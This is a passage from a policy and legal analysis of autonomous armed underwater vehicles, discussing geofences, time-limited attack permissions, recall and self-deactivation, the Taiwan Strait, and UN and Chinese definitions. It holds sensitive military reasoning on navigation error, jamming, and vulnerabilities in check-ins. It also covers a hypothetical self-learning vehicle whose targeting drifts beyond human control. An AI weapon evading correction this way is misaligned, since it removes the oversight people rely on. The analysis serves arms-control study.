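These margins are still too small if the errors are typical values, because about a third of errors will be larger. If the position error across the boundary follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.2 km, then at the edge of the smaller fence it would exceed 4.2 km in the dangerous direction about 16% of the time. A margin of three standard deviations would cut that to about 0.1%, but the UUV could then attack in only 2% of the square.

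A commander can recover most of the lost area by having the UUV surface for a satellite fix shortly before it reaches the square. If it gets the fix 50 km away, an error of 0.5% of the distance travelled amounts to 250 metres on arrival. Surfacing risks detection, however, and an enemy could jam or fake the satellite signal. A false fix is especially dangerous because the software would enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

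Sound beacons on the seabed could give a UUV position fixes without it having to surface, though someone would have to install them first. They might also legally count as part of the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the UN expert group's adopted text describes a LAWS as weapons and components "operating together", and argues that this could bring supporting sensors into a legal weapons review. That would be sensible for a fenced UUV, because a review that tested only the torpedo and the classifier would miss the navigation system that keeps attacks inside the boundary.

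Water depth also affects how accurately a UUV can navigate. The instrument in *Analytical Covariance Propagation* can measure speed over the ground only within 89 metres of the seabed, though others have a longer range. Much of the Taiwan Strait is shallow enough, and the middle of the strait is less than 100 km from Chinese ports, so a Chinese UUV could arrive with a small position error. East of Taiwan, where the sea is thousands of metres deep, a UUV that could not measure its speed over the seabed might drift without detecting it. An undetected current of one knot would carry it 18.5 km in ten hours. A fence is therefore easier to enforce in the strait, where shipping is dense, than in the open ocean, where there may be fewer civilians to protect.

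### How long permission should last

Time limits are much easier to enforce than area limits. A quartz clock that runs fast by ten parts per million gains about three seconds in 90 hours, so a UUV without an accurate position can still determine almost exactly when its permission expires.

A commander might use satellite images, patrol aircraft and ships' radio broadcasts to find out which ships are in the 40 km square. A ship travelling at 15 knots crosses the square in about 86 minutes. In that time, nearly every moving ship the commander knew about could have left and been replaced by others. This could happen about 60 times during a 90-hour mission. The commander would still know roughly how much traffic to expect, but not which ships were there.

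A longer permission also puts more ships at risk. Suppose 100 merchant ships cross the square each day, and the software mistakes 0.2% of them for warships, the rate for the stricter threshold in the earlier example. In two hours the vehicle encounters about eight merchant ships, and the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.017. In four days it encounters 400, and the expected number is 0.8. If the area is also twice as wide and twice as many ships cross it, the number rises to 1.6, nearly 100 times the figure for two hours in the smaller square. These figures assume that the vehicle detects every ship and has enough torpedoes.

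Permission to attack for a short time in a small area can therefore involve more human judgment than permission for a long time in a large area, even if nobody approves the individual attack in either case. A commander who permits attacks for the next two hours in a small area that an aircraft has just searched is judging an actual situation, including whether a ferry or hospital ship is nearby, while one who permits attacks for a month across a whole sea can judge only the general risk.

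Permission to attack must also be recent. A UUV could have orders to attack only between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. on its fourth day at sea, but the commander's information would be more than three days old when those two hours began. A navy should therefore limit both how long the permission lasts and how soon after the human decision it must begin. Unlocking the weapon by radio when the vehicle surfaces nearby would satisfy both limits.

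### Fences, exclusion zones and neutral waters

A geofence is an instruction that keeps an armed vehicle within a set area, and a navy can keep it secret. An exclusion zone is a public warning that a state at war will restrict or endanger shipping in a particular area, and it is meant to keep civilians out. A navy might use the same coordinates for both.

The San Remo Manual does not allow a navy to treat every ship in such a zone as a target. The same law applies inside and outside the zone, so a merchant ship that ignores the warning does not become a lawful target just by being there. The zone's size, location and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The navy must publicly announce the zone's boundaries, duration and restrictions, and provide safe passage for neutral ships where necessary. Minefields have separate notification rules.

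A warning that reduces civilian traffic can make a UUV's mistakes much rarer, as in the earlier classifier example. But enemy warships also learn from the warning where to be careful, which makes an ambush less likely to work. If a navy keeps the area secret to preserve surprise, more civilian ships will pass through it.

During the Falklands War in May 1982, the British submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside Britain's declared exclusion zone, which shows that such a zone does not necessarily limit attacks. An enemy warship on the high seas was a lawful target with or without a zone, but the submarine's rules of engagement did not permit the attack until ministers in London changed them. A submerged UUV could not receive such a change, so its geographic limit would stay in force even if the government wanted to tighten or loosen it.

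Neutral waters impose a firmer limit. They include a neutral country's territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its baselines. The San Remo Manual prohibits a warring navy from attacking ships in these waters or launching attacks from them on ships elsewhere. A UUV near a neutral coast would therefore need both an arming limit and a target limit, each with a safety margin. With the 8.9 km margin, the target limit would have to be about 31 km from the baseline.

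### The Taiwan Strait

The Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes and is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A 12-nautical-mile territorial sea on each side leaves about 86 km in the middle. If China allowed UUV attacks across a full 40 km square there and warned ships to stay 8.9 km clear of it, the danger area would be almost 58 km wide. That would leave about 28 km for traffic in both directions, unless ships used the waters closer to shore.

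The likely opponents in a war over Taiwan hold the coasts on both sides of the Taiwan Strait, so the strait would probably contain many neutral ships but no neutral territorial sea. Japan's island of Yonaguni is about 110 km east of Taiwan, and its waters would be neutral if Japan stayed out of the war. China might argue that the law of neutrality did not apply while the war involved only Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory. That argument would fail if the United States joined the war.

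A fence in the strait would limit where a vehicle could attack ships, but it would not protect a ferry or hospital ship inside it that the software mistook for a warship. A fence can increase the danger if commanders draw it around a chokepoint because they expect to find targets there. It does protect ships well outside it, even when the classifier is useless. A target class and a fence are therefore complementary, but neither fully compensates for a weakness in the other.

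### Area and duration in the UN texts

States agreed in principle to such limits before the recent negotiations. According to Digital Watch, the GGE's 2023 report said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. At the 2025 consultation that Varella covered, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target. If they can, such limits are among the main ways to do it.

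The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contained two relevant measures. One would restrict the scale of an operation, including its duration, its geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. A cap on attacks would be useful for a UUV because it would also limit how many ships the vehicle could attack by mistake. The other measure would confine the weapon's operation to "a defined perimeter", which most naturally describes a limit on travel and leaves unclear whether a UUV inside the perimeter could attack a ship outside it.

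The draft presented these measures as ways to ensure human judgment and control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had moved that concept from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. A sceptical state could then more easily object that limits on area and time were new obligations rather than a restatement of existing law.

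Time and area also came up in the debate over which weapons the text should cover. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the 31 August 2026 meeting, Pakistan said the central case was a munition sent against a category of objects "over a wide area and an extended period". Switzerland worried that a "specific group of targets" could mean all the tanks in a populated area. Brazil argued that a weapon able to search for hours or days raises effectively the same problems as an autonomous one, even if a person has chosen its target. Brazil's proposed wording on the time and circumstances of the attack would have addressed the delay that a limit on duration does not cover.

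China's 2022 working paper sets no limit on area or duration, and on 1 September 2026 China objected to the draft's wording on both. A day earlier, it had asked the group to delete a sentence that counts a weapon as a possible LAWS even if a person has described its potential targets, because the sentence might cover existing missiles. If the group had accepted both points, a navy could have argued that the text did not cover a UUV given a list of target ship types. The text would also have been less specific about the UUVs it did cover.

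The group kept the sentence on potential targets. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), one of the control measures in the revised draft that the chair presented on 3 September was essentially in line with the 2023 report, but clarified to make it operational. This was probably the measure on scale, since the 2023 report had called for the same limits.

China's objection has some merit, because an enemy destroyer remains a military target when it leaves the permitted area, and a rigid boundary could stop a lawful attack. But the objection is weaker for a submerged UUV out of contact, since nobody can check its target or adjust the boundary. As the ICRC pointed out, the draft also set no maximum area or duration. A navy could therefore have let the vehicle operate across the entire Philippine Sea for a month.

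## Abort, recall and self-deactivation

A vehicle's target list and geofence stay the same after it sails, even if the war ends while it is under water. A navy might therefore also want an abort option, meaning a way to stop an attack or a mission after launch, by human command or a built-in rule. Officials who say a weapon "can be stopped" could mean any of four things, which need different amounts of contact with the vehicle and take different amounts of time.

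| What "can be stopped" may mean | Mechanism | Contact needed | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt: a person stops an attack in progress | A command to the torpedo | Continuous, all the way to the torpedo | Seconds by wire; 30 seconds by sound over 45 km |
| Recall: a person calls off the mission at the next contact | An order that the vehicle collects at a check-in or receives by broadcast | At intervals, or receive-only | The time until the next contact that works |
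| Stand-down: the vehicle locks its weapons by itself | A timer, or a rule such as "lock if the navigation system fails" | None | The time left on the timer; a condition may never occur |
| Harmlessness after use: a spent weapon can no longer explode | A torpedo that shuts down and sinks, or a mine whose battery runs out | None | Minutes for a torpedo; possibly years for a mine |

### Halt and recall

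A submarine's crew can already steer some torpedoes away from a ship or shut them down after launch. They do this through a thin wire that unspools from both the submarine and the torpedo as they move apart. If the wire breaks, the torpedo normally continues, guided by its own sonar.

On a UUV, the wire would lead to a computer instead of a crew, so an officer elsewhere would also need a live link to the UUV. Ma and colleagues thought wire guidance was impossible for UUVs with current technology. If a navy solved that problem and had an officer 45 km away in contact by sound, news of the launch would take 30 seconds to reach the officer, and a stop order would take another 30 seconds to reach the UUV. If the torpedo ran for eight minutes, the officer would have about seven minutes to decide. With no link to the UUV, the officer would not know about the launch.

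Recall needs less contact but takes longer. If a UUV checks in every 12 hours, a recall order may take 12 hours to reach it, or 24 if one check-in fails.

One-way broadcasts can shorten that delay, because a stop order is short enough to send by very-low-frequency radio. If headquarters keeps repeating the order and the UUV rises to listen every three hours, the order arrives within about three hours, and the UUV doesn't have to transmit anything. A vehicle without a suitable receiver would have to surface to listen, and the AJX002 may lack one.

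### Stand-down and harmlessness after use

A timer is the most dependable abort option because it works without the vehicle receiving a message or knowing its position. Engineers can also make the vehicle lock its weapons when its battery runs low, when an instrument fails or when it leaves its permitted area. These safeguards work only if the vehicle can detect the triggering condition, so a UUV that drifts out of its permitted area without registering the error will stay armed.

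The navy also has to decide what the vehicle does after it stands down. It could lock its weapons and sail home, wait for new orders or sink itself. If standing down destroys an expensive vehicle, the navy has a reason to set a long timer. Locking the weapons is cheaper and reversible, so the navy can set a much shorter timer.

A torpedo can also still be running when the timer expires. If the permission ends at 09:00 and the UUV fires at 08:58, an eight-minute run ends at 09:06. To prevent this, the software would have to stop launching torpedoes eight minutes early, or the torpedo would need its own timer.

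Making a weapon harmless after use can protect ships that pass later, but it doesn't protect the ship under attack. The 1907 convention required torpedoes to become harmless if they missed. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines distinguishes three ways to make a mine harmless. A self-destruct mechanism blows it up, a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The protocol excludes anti-ship mines at sea, but the UN drafts on autonomous weapons use the same three terms.

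### Two default rules

A navy that relies on messages must also decide what a vehicle should do when it receives none. It can let the vehicle attack unless told to stop, so that permission lasts until someone cancels it or the mission ends. Or it can make each permission expire after a set period, with the weapons locked until a new one arrives.

A hypothetical UUV checks in every 12 hours and has three days left on its mission timer. It checks in at 06:00 on Monday. At 08:00 the two governments declare an immediate ceasefire, but the next check-in is ten hours away. An enemy destroyer passes at 14:00. The table shows what happens under the first rule and under two versions of the second, one with 12-hour permissions and one with three-hour permissions.

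| Time | Attack unless told to stop | Safe unless renewed (12 hours) | Safe unless renewed (3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00, check-in | Armed | Armed until 18:00 | Armed until 09:00 |
| 08:00, ceasefire | Armed | Armed | Armed |
| 09:00 | Armed | Armed | Weapons lock |
| 14:00, destroyer passes | Attacks | Attacks | Holds fire |
| 18:00, if the check-in works | Receives the stop order and locks | Receives no renewal and locks | Stays locked |
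| 18:00, if the check-in fails | Stays armed | Locks | Stays locked |
| Thursday 06:00, if every check-in fails | Mission timer expires and weapons lock | Still locked | Still locked |

A safe default does not save the destroyer if each permission lasts until the next check-in. With 12-hour permissions, the vehicle attacks six hours after the ceasefire under both rules. The rules differ only if the 18:00 check-in fails. In that case, the vehicle that needs a renewal locks its weapons on Monday evening, while the one that needs a stop order could stay armed until Thursday morning, 70 hours after the ceasefire.

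Shorter permissions make a much larger difference. Suppose a ceasefire is equally likely at any moment between check-ins. If permission lasts *P* hours and check-ins are *T* hours apart, with *P* no longer than *T*, the chance that the ceasefire finds the vehicle armed is *P*/*T*. If it does, an average of *P*/2 hours of permission remain. The vehicle therefore stays armed after the ceasefire for an average of:

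*P*/*T* × *P*/2 = *P*²/2*T* hours

Shortening the permission from 12 hours to three reduces the average period of danger from six hours to about 22 minutes, but it also leaves the vehicle unable to attack for three-quarters of the day.

Governments can reduce the problem by announcing a ceasefire in advance. Negotiators signed the Korean armistice at about 10:00 on 27 July 1953, and it took effect 12 hours later. That much notice would let every UUV on a 12-hour schedule check in once before the ceasefire began. A UUV that missed its check-in could still attack after the ceasefire began, unless its permission to attack had expired.

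### Military objections to a safe default

**A locked UUV loses opportunities to attack.** If warships pass at random times, a vehicle permitted to attack for three hours in every 12 will be locked when about three-quarters of them pass. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) recognises this kind of loss, saying that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

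A commander can recover some of these opportunities by timing the permission for when the enemy is expected to pass, based on intelligence reports. A locked UUV can also follow a ship and surface to request permission. But neither method helps much against a destroyer that arrives unexpectedly and leaves quickly, so the rule does make the UUV less useful militarily.

**An enemy could disarm the vehicles by cutting communications.** Jamming a satellite link or destroying a transmitter ashore might lock the weapons on every UUV that depends on it. A navy could respond by issuing permissions that outlast several check-ins. If each lasted 48 hours, the enemy would have to block contact for about two days to lock the weapons. The navy could still send a stop order at any check-in that worked, but a vehicle that lost contact just before a ceasefire might stay armed for almost 48 hours after it.

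The opposite rule, which lets a vehicle attack until told to stop, is also vulnerable, because jamming or a broken antenna can keep it attacking after its own government has agreed to peace. A navy at the start of a major war might accept that risk because it expects jamming and does not expect an early ceasefire. That reasoning is much weaker in a crisis or a limited war, when a government may want to stop at short notice and one sunk ship could restart the fighting.

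Frequent check-ins can expose the vehicle. A navy using three-hour permissions would have to renew them eight times to keep a UUV armed all day. If the vehicle surfaced for each renewal, an enemy would have eight chances a day to detect it instead of two.

Broadcasting the renewals would resolve much of this objection, because a renewal can be as short as a stop order and the vehicle can receive it without transmitting. The vehicle would still have to rise to a shallow depth, which takes time and brings it closer to enemy sensors. An enemy would also probably attack the transmitters early in a war. A navy could prepare for that by letting permission narrow over time instead of ending all at once. For example, a vehicle that had missed two renewals might still be allowed to attack warships, but only in a small area that merchant ships avoid.

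### Authentication and silence

An enemy who could forge a stop order could disarm every UUV that received it. The vehicle therefore has to authenticate the order by checking that its own headquarters sent it and that nobody has altered it.

The vehicle can check that a stop order is genuine by using a secret key that it shares with headquarters. Headquarters uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and sends the code with the message. The vehicle repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if the codes match. The message also needs a date or serial number. Otherwise, an enemy could record a genuine stop order during an exercise and replay it in a war.

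Strict checks can also make the vehicle reject a genuine order, perhaps because interference has corrupted a few characters or someone has loaded the wrong key. A vehicle that obeys a false stop order misses an attack, but one that rejects a genuine stop order may sink a ship after the war has ended. A navy could therefore reasonably demand stronger proof for an order that arms the vehicle than for one that locks it. The Pentagon directive requires safeguards that match the harm "unauthorized parties" could do by interfering with a weapon, but it does not compare these two errors.

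Even a perfectly authenticated broadcast goes unacknowledged. If headquarters sends a stop order and receives no reply, the commander cannot tell whether the vehicle missed the order, locked its weapons and stayed silent as instructed, or flooded and sank.

Navies have faced the same uncertainty with crewed submarines. On 4 May 1945, Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop attacking. The next day, U-853 torpedoed the American collier *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 people. American ships then sank the submarine, killing everyone aboard, so historians still do not know whether its captain had received the order.

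A commander knows more about a vehicle's status if its permission to attack expires by default. If permission lasts until someone cancels it, a commander who gets no reply has to assume that the vehicle is still armed. If permission expires, the commander only has to stop renewing it, and knows without hearing from the vehicle when the last permission will run out. This depends on the timer and the lock working. A navy can test both in port, but it cannot test beforehand whether a particular message will get through in wartime.

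### What the UN draft and national policies require

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS listed deactivation among the measures states should use to ensure human judgment and control. Under the draft, states should ensure that someone can switch these weapons off "in a timely manner", build in mechanisms for the weapons to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or do both.

Because of the words "and/or", a state could follow the measure by fitting only a self-destruct timer, even if no person could stop the weapon after launch. The UUV in the ceasefire example might comply because it had a three-day timer that permanently disabled its weapons, even though it had sunk a destroyer six hours after the ceasefire. The draft also doesn't define "timely", which could mean before the torpedo hits or before the end of the week. In September 2026, China proposed that states incorporate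 such capabilities "as needed", which would have left even more to each government.

The American directive contains several requirements that bear on stopping a weapon:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
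- Where a weapon uses AI, people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" it if it shows unintended behaviour.

A UUV that is out of contact cannot receive further input, so the first requirement in effect means it must stand down. This is stricter than the UN draft in one respect, because the weapon must stop when it can no longer do what its commander intended within the set limits. But a ceasefire changes the commander's intention without changing the limits stored in the vehicle, which cannot be updated while it is out of contact. An attack on the destroyer at 14:00 would also not be unintended behaviour in the usual sense, since the software would be working as its designers planned.

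The directive defines an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but it does not require all autonomous weapons to be operator-supervised. It does not ban a UUV that hunts warships while out of contact, though three senior officials would have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

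The directive excludes mines and wire-guided torpedoes. Excluding the torpedoes makes sense because an operator is already steering them. The exclusion of mines is more significant, because a weapon like CAPTOR could presumably recognise and attack a submarine by itself without meeting any of the directive's requirements.

The American rules may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum that ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026 also requires the Pentagon to review it every year. The memorandum requires "controllability" in AI systems, meaning that people can observe what a system does and correct it. That could strengthen the rules on deactivation, but an operator cannot monitor a submerged vehicle that sends no reports.

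A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review. Outsiders would therefore have difficulty measuring the effect of any change.

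NATO's 2021 principles for military AI also include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. So does a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which dozens of countries have joined but China has not. Like the American directive, both cover systems that malfunction but not systems that correctly carry out an outdated order.

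### Evidence about Chinese vehicles

The Chinese evidence for a stop function on an armed UUV is indirect. In the ambush that Ma and colleagues describe, UUVs surface at intervals to collect orders and could receive a stop order then. Their article also describes a commander on the loop, which normally means a person can intervene. Poly's export package for the UUV300CB includes satellite radio and a shore station, so a buyer could presumably recall the vehicle while its antenna was above water.

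These sources describe a concept and a product for sale. They show that operators would have opportunities to send a stop order, but not that any vehicle in Chinese service would lock its weapons on receiving one. They also don't show which default rule the navy would choose for a vehicle that misses a check-in. Zhao and Su's praise for systems that act on "authority given beforehand" suggests that some in the navy would prefer to let such a vehicle keep attacking, but their article is not doctrine. China's policy that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time" suggests that the vehicle should stop, but the policy is a diplomatic commitment and doesn't show what engineers have built.

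## Whether these limits satisfy China's definition and replace human judgment

A navy would probably combine target classes, fences, timers and stop orders, since each covers a weakness in the others. The five invented cases below test such combinations against China's definition and the UN expert group's text. None describes a known Chinese vehicle.

- The minelayer carries influence mines to coordinates that an officer chose, releases them and returns to port. The mines fire at ships whose signatures match large warships. They have no receiver, and a timer disables them after 60 days.
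- The formation hunter carries torpedoes. A commander has found three enemy destroyers sailing together on satellite imagery and sends the UUV to attack them. It stays submerged and out of contact for four days.
- The fenced hunter may torpedo any enemy destroyer inside a square 40 km on each side. It is also out of contact for four days.
- The renewed hunter has the fenced hunter's orders but checks in every 12 hours. Its weapons lock if a check-in brings no new permission.
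- The learner starts with the fenced hunter's orders and is out of contact too, but its software keeps revising what it accepts as a destroyer, based on the ships it hears at sea.

Each torpedo-armed vehicle also has a timer that locks its weapons after four days.

| Case | Lethal | No human control during the task | No way to terminate | Kills regardless of target | Evolves beyond expectations | China's ban applies | Acceptable to China | LAWS by the GGE's capability test |
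|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minelayer | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Formation hunter | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Fenced hunter | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Renewed hunter | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Learner | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Not at launch | Disputed | Not at launch | Probably not | Yes |

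China's ban would cover none of these vehicles when they sail. Even if every disputed entry became a "yes", the ban could cover only the vehicle that learns, because the others choose between targets and never learn. A contact mine comes closer to meeting the ban's definition than those others do, because nobody can control or stop it after a crew lays it and it can sink any ship that hits it. The ban wouldn't cover the mine either, because it doesn't learn.

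### The disputed entries

Human control is disputed in every row because people wrote all five sets of orders before launch. If those orders count as control "during the entire process of executing a task", all five vehicles are under human control. Otherwise, every vehicle except the renewed hunter clearly lacks it. The renewed hunter's entry also depends on whether the task is the whole patrol or one attack. An officer intervenes in the patrol twice a day but takes no part in individual attacks, which may begin and end between two check-ins.

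Whether an operation can be terminated is disputed when only a timer can end it, because the timer will stop the operation but nobody can stop it sooner. The renewed hunter avoids this problem because headquarters can end its mission by withholding the next permission.

Only the vehicle that keeps learning at sea might evolve "in a degree exceeding human expectations". Its engineers presumably expected the software to adjust to wear on a destroyer's engines, but probably not to start classifying a certain tanker's noise as a target because that tanker often sails with destroyers. Nobody corrects the software at sea, and if it learns from its own guesses as if they were right, one mistake can make the next more likely.

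If the learner's software deteriorated until it fired at every ship, the learner might meet all five of China's criteria by the fourth day. The ban would then cover a vehicle that it had not covered in port, and nobody would be in contact with the vehicle to notice. Legal reviewers would therefore have to assess how the software could change after launch, as well as its current state.

The "acceptable" column depends mainly on China's requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time". Nobody can suspend the minelayer's mines or the three vehicles that are out of contact. The renewed hunter's operators can suspend it, but they may have to wait up to 12 hours. That fails the ordinary meaning of "at any time", though China could argue that the requirement should allow some delay for a submerged vehicle. Any of the five would also be unacceptable if its target recognition was too poor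 to satisfy the duty of distinction, however closely people controlled it.

Under the GGE's text, the minelayer's status depends on its mines, because the vehicle doesn't identify targets. Unlike a contact mine, an influence mine that compares signatures arguably identifies its target. But at the 2025 consultation that Varella covered, the United States cited the existing rules on naval mines as another reason to leave contact mines out of the talks, and that reason would also apply to influence mines. The ICRC argued there that "identify" should refer to the system's own search for a matching object, not to the settings people choose beforehand, because otherwise most weapons of concern would fall outside the definition. Under that interpretation, the minelayer's mines probably count as LAWS.

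The formation hunter is difficult to classify because the chair's two explanations support different conclusions. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The same UUV could later be given the fenced hunter's orders, so it already has the fenced hunter's capability. But the exception for a specific group of targets depends on what people have decided for one particular attack.

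Software is also still poor at telling individual ships apart by sound, so the UUV might in practice look for several destroyers near a predicted position. That amounts to searching for a target class within a set area. Unless engineers can show that the vehicle recognises the formation itself, it is safer to treat the vehicle as a LAWS.

### Whether orders given before launch count as control

The number of these vehicles that fall between China's two categories depends on whether orders given before launch count as human control. If they do, a timer that people set before launch should arguably count as suspension by people too. The table applies each reading consistently to both control and suspension.

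| Case | Orders given before launch count | They do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Minelayer | Acceptable, if accurate enough | In the gap |
| Formation hunter | Acceptable, if accurate enough | In the gap |
| Fenced hunter | Acceptable, if accurate enough | In the gap |
| Renewed hunter | Acceptable, if accurate enough | In the gap, unless China accepts control at intervals |
| Learner | In the gap, because its orders no longer settle its targets | In the gap at launch, possibly banned later |

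The wording of China's 2022 working paper favours the stricter reading. Paragraph 7 describes autonomy as a way to accomplish the "missions assigned by human beings". If assigning a mission were enough for human control, every autonomous weapon would meet that standard, and the proposed ban would prohibit nothing.

Paragraph 9 gives some support to an intermediate reading. China divides the killing chain into "observation, orientation, decision, action" and argues that autonomy at certain links does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. The formation hunter's commander has carried out the first three steps at least once, and the vehicle repeats them when it arrives. The fenced hunter detects a ship, classifies it, applies the rule and fires without anyone having seen it. Its commander could claim only to have made the decision, and only in general terms.

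China's negotiating position favours the looser reading. In September 2026 its delegate wanted to keep the clarification that human control need not be constant, and asked for deactivation only "as needed". That position could allow a vehicle that hunts for targets within a fenced area. A diplomat who relied on this reading would have to explain what the second characteristic in the 2022 definition still excludes.

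### UNIDIR's naval scenarios

Invented cases can be too tidy, so it helps to compare these with scenarios others wrote for a similar purpose. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) set their scenarios in a fictional war between two coastal states, Alpha and Beta. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. UNIDIR scheduled four workshops on them for delegates during the GGE's final session (UNODA, 2026). The compendium deliberately leaves its legal questions for users to answer.

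In one naval scenario, Beta wants to deny Alpha's warships a chokepoint of reefs and narrow channels that neutral ships also use. It can have an autonomous system lay mines along chosen lanes, or deploy armed systems that attack naval vessels entering a defined zone. Persi Paoli and colleagues list risks including unclear boundaries, mines that end up outside the intended area, and mistaken attacks on neutral ships. They also ask whether a ship's presence in the zone could ever be enough to make it a target. For merchant ships the answer should be no, because under the law on exclusion zones, entering one does not make them military objectives.

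They also ask whether a mine's detonation triggers the duty in the Second Geneva Convention to search for the shipwrecked after an engagement. This question applies to all five vehicles. If a fenced hunter sinks a destroyer and sends no report, its own government will not know that anyone is in the water. The torpedo has already revealed that something is nearby, so the vehicle could leave behind a radio buoy that transmits the position of the attack, but none of the limits on target, area and time would require this.

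In another scenario, each side sends a submarine to the same waters with standing orders to attack an enemy submarine it positively identifies within a set sector. Those orders specify a target class and a geographical limit, much like the fenced hunter's. The scenario then adds complications such as merchant ships overhead, uncertain range and a lost link to an autonomous system. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what would keep the proportionality assessment valid "immediately prior to each strike", especially if orders change. A timer or a fence cannot keep it valid by itself, because neither responds to anything the vehicle has not sensed.

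A weapon that learns would also create a problem for mine-clearance crews. In one scenario, Alpha's crews encounter underwater devices whose acoustic behaviour suggests that they adapt their triggers. Crews usually clear mines by working out what sets them off. If a weapon changes its triggers at sea, even the navy that deployed it may be unable to tell crews after the war what will set it off.

### The argument that a person has already decided

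Supporters of advance limits can make their case in four steps:

1. A person chose the target class, the area, the time and the stopping rule.
2. Those choices determine which ships the vehicle may attack.
3. The person knew enough when making them to judge that the attacks would be lawful.
4. That person remains responsible for the result.

If all four are true, a person has decided on every attack the vehicle makes, though earlier than usual. This argument has force because a headquarters that orders a crewed submarine to sink destroyers in a patrol area makes the same choices, and few people would deny that it has made a decision.

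On a crewed submarine, the captain adds a second judgment to that of headquarters by deciding whether a particular ship is the kind headquarters meant and whether sinking it still makes sense. Delegating the decision to attack before launch removes this second judgment, so more depends on headquarters' general choices. Engineers can replace part of the captain's role with software, such as recognizing a destroyer, but not easily the ability to notice that the orders no longer fit.

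**The orders may not determine the targets**, because rules written in advance cannot cover every case. Suppose a destroyer's crew decides to surrender and heads for a neutral port under its own power. The ship still sounds like any other destroyer, so the fenced hunter may fire with high confidence. A commonly proposed safeguard, having the software hold fire whenever it is unsure, helps with unfamiliar sounds but not with a familiar sound in an unfamiliar situation. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask how designers would make a system recognise uncertainty and how much of it they would accept.

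For the learner, the second step fails altogether. The commander chose the original description of a destroyer, but the software may have replaced it by the time of the attack. Human Rights Watch wanted to keep a measure that lets only a human change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and the learner would violate it. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would break humanitarian law. A learner that stayed within limits set by people might comply with that rule, but its operators would need to know that it had stayed within them.

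**The commander's knowledge may be out of date.** Singapore noted in the same debate that the legal test is what effects people anticipate, and that perfect prediction isn't required. That is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty before an attack, but it doesn't settle when people must anticipate the effects. If the fenced hunter's attack legally begins at launch, information that is three days old when the vehicle fires its torpedo may be good enough. But nobody has assessed the attack if it begins when the vehicle selects a ship.

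In a joint statement, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University wanted those planning an attack to anticipate its effects in the circumstances "ruling at the time", which fits the later date better. The duty of constant care that Norway cited also favours the later date. Renewal would reduce the problem whichever date is right, because the renewed hunter's orders are never more than 12 hours old.

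**Proportionality depends on the facts of the particular attack.** Suppose one enemy destroyer in 100 is carrying 300 evacuees and the rest carry none. Each attack then endangers three civilians on average, which a commander might judge acceptable for sinking a destroyer. But a person who knew which destroyer carried the evacuees might refuse to attack it. A commander deciding before launch can only weigh the average risk, even though proportionality is supposed to be judged separately for each attack.

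Supporters reply that an attacker who has no reasonable way to learn about the evacuees does not break the law by failing to know. They also argue that a commander can plan for the worst case and send the vehicle only where even the highest plausible civilian harm would not be excessive. The second reply is the better one for a warship far out at sea, but in this example the evacuees are aboard the target, so emptier waters would not protect them. The first reply is weaker if the navy chose not to find out, for example by ordering the vehicle to stay silent when it could have surfaced to get an update. Whether that order was justified depends on how feasible contact was.

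### Who answers for a delegated attack

Suppose the fenced hunter sinks a ferry on its third day. An officer approved the target class, engineers set the score at which the software would fire, analysts supplied the recordings, and someone else estimated how many ferries would be in the area. Each may have acted reasonably on what the others had told them. Their government would still be responsible for its armed forces, but a court might struggle to find a person at fault. Prosecutors in a war crimes case usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and none of these people intended to sink a ferry.

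In a related criticism of China's scheme, Mako's Lieber Institute article argues that commanders must answer for violations of humanitarian law, but that establishing who is accountable becomes considerably harder when a highly autonomous weapon relies on "appropriate" human involvement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, goes further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The coalition considers users' understanding of how a weapon works a key part of that control, and an officer who approves a class without knowing the software's error rate lacks part of that understanding.

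This objection is serious, but a navy could answer much of it by requiring one named officer to approve the whole set of limits and record the expected risk. In the earlier illustration, 100 merchant ships crossed the square each day and the software mistook 0.2% of them for warships. If the mistakes are independent, and the vehicle detects every ship and has enough torpedoes, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in four days is:

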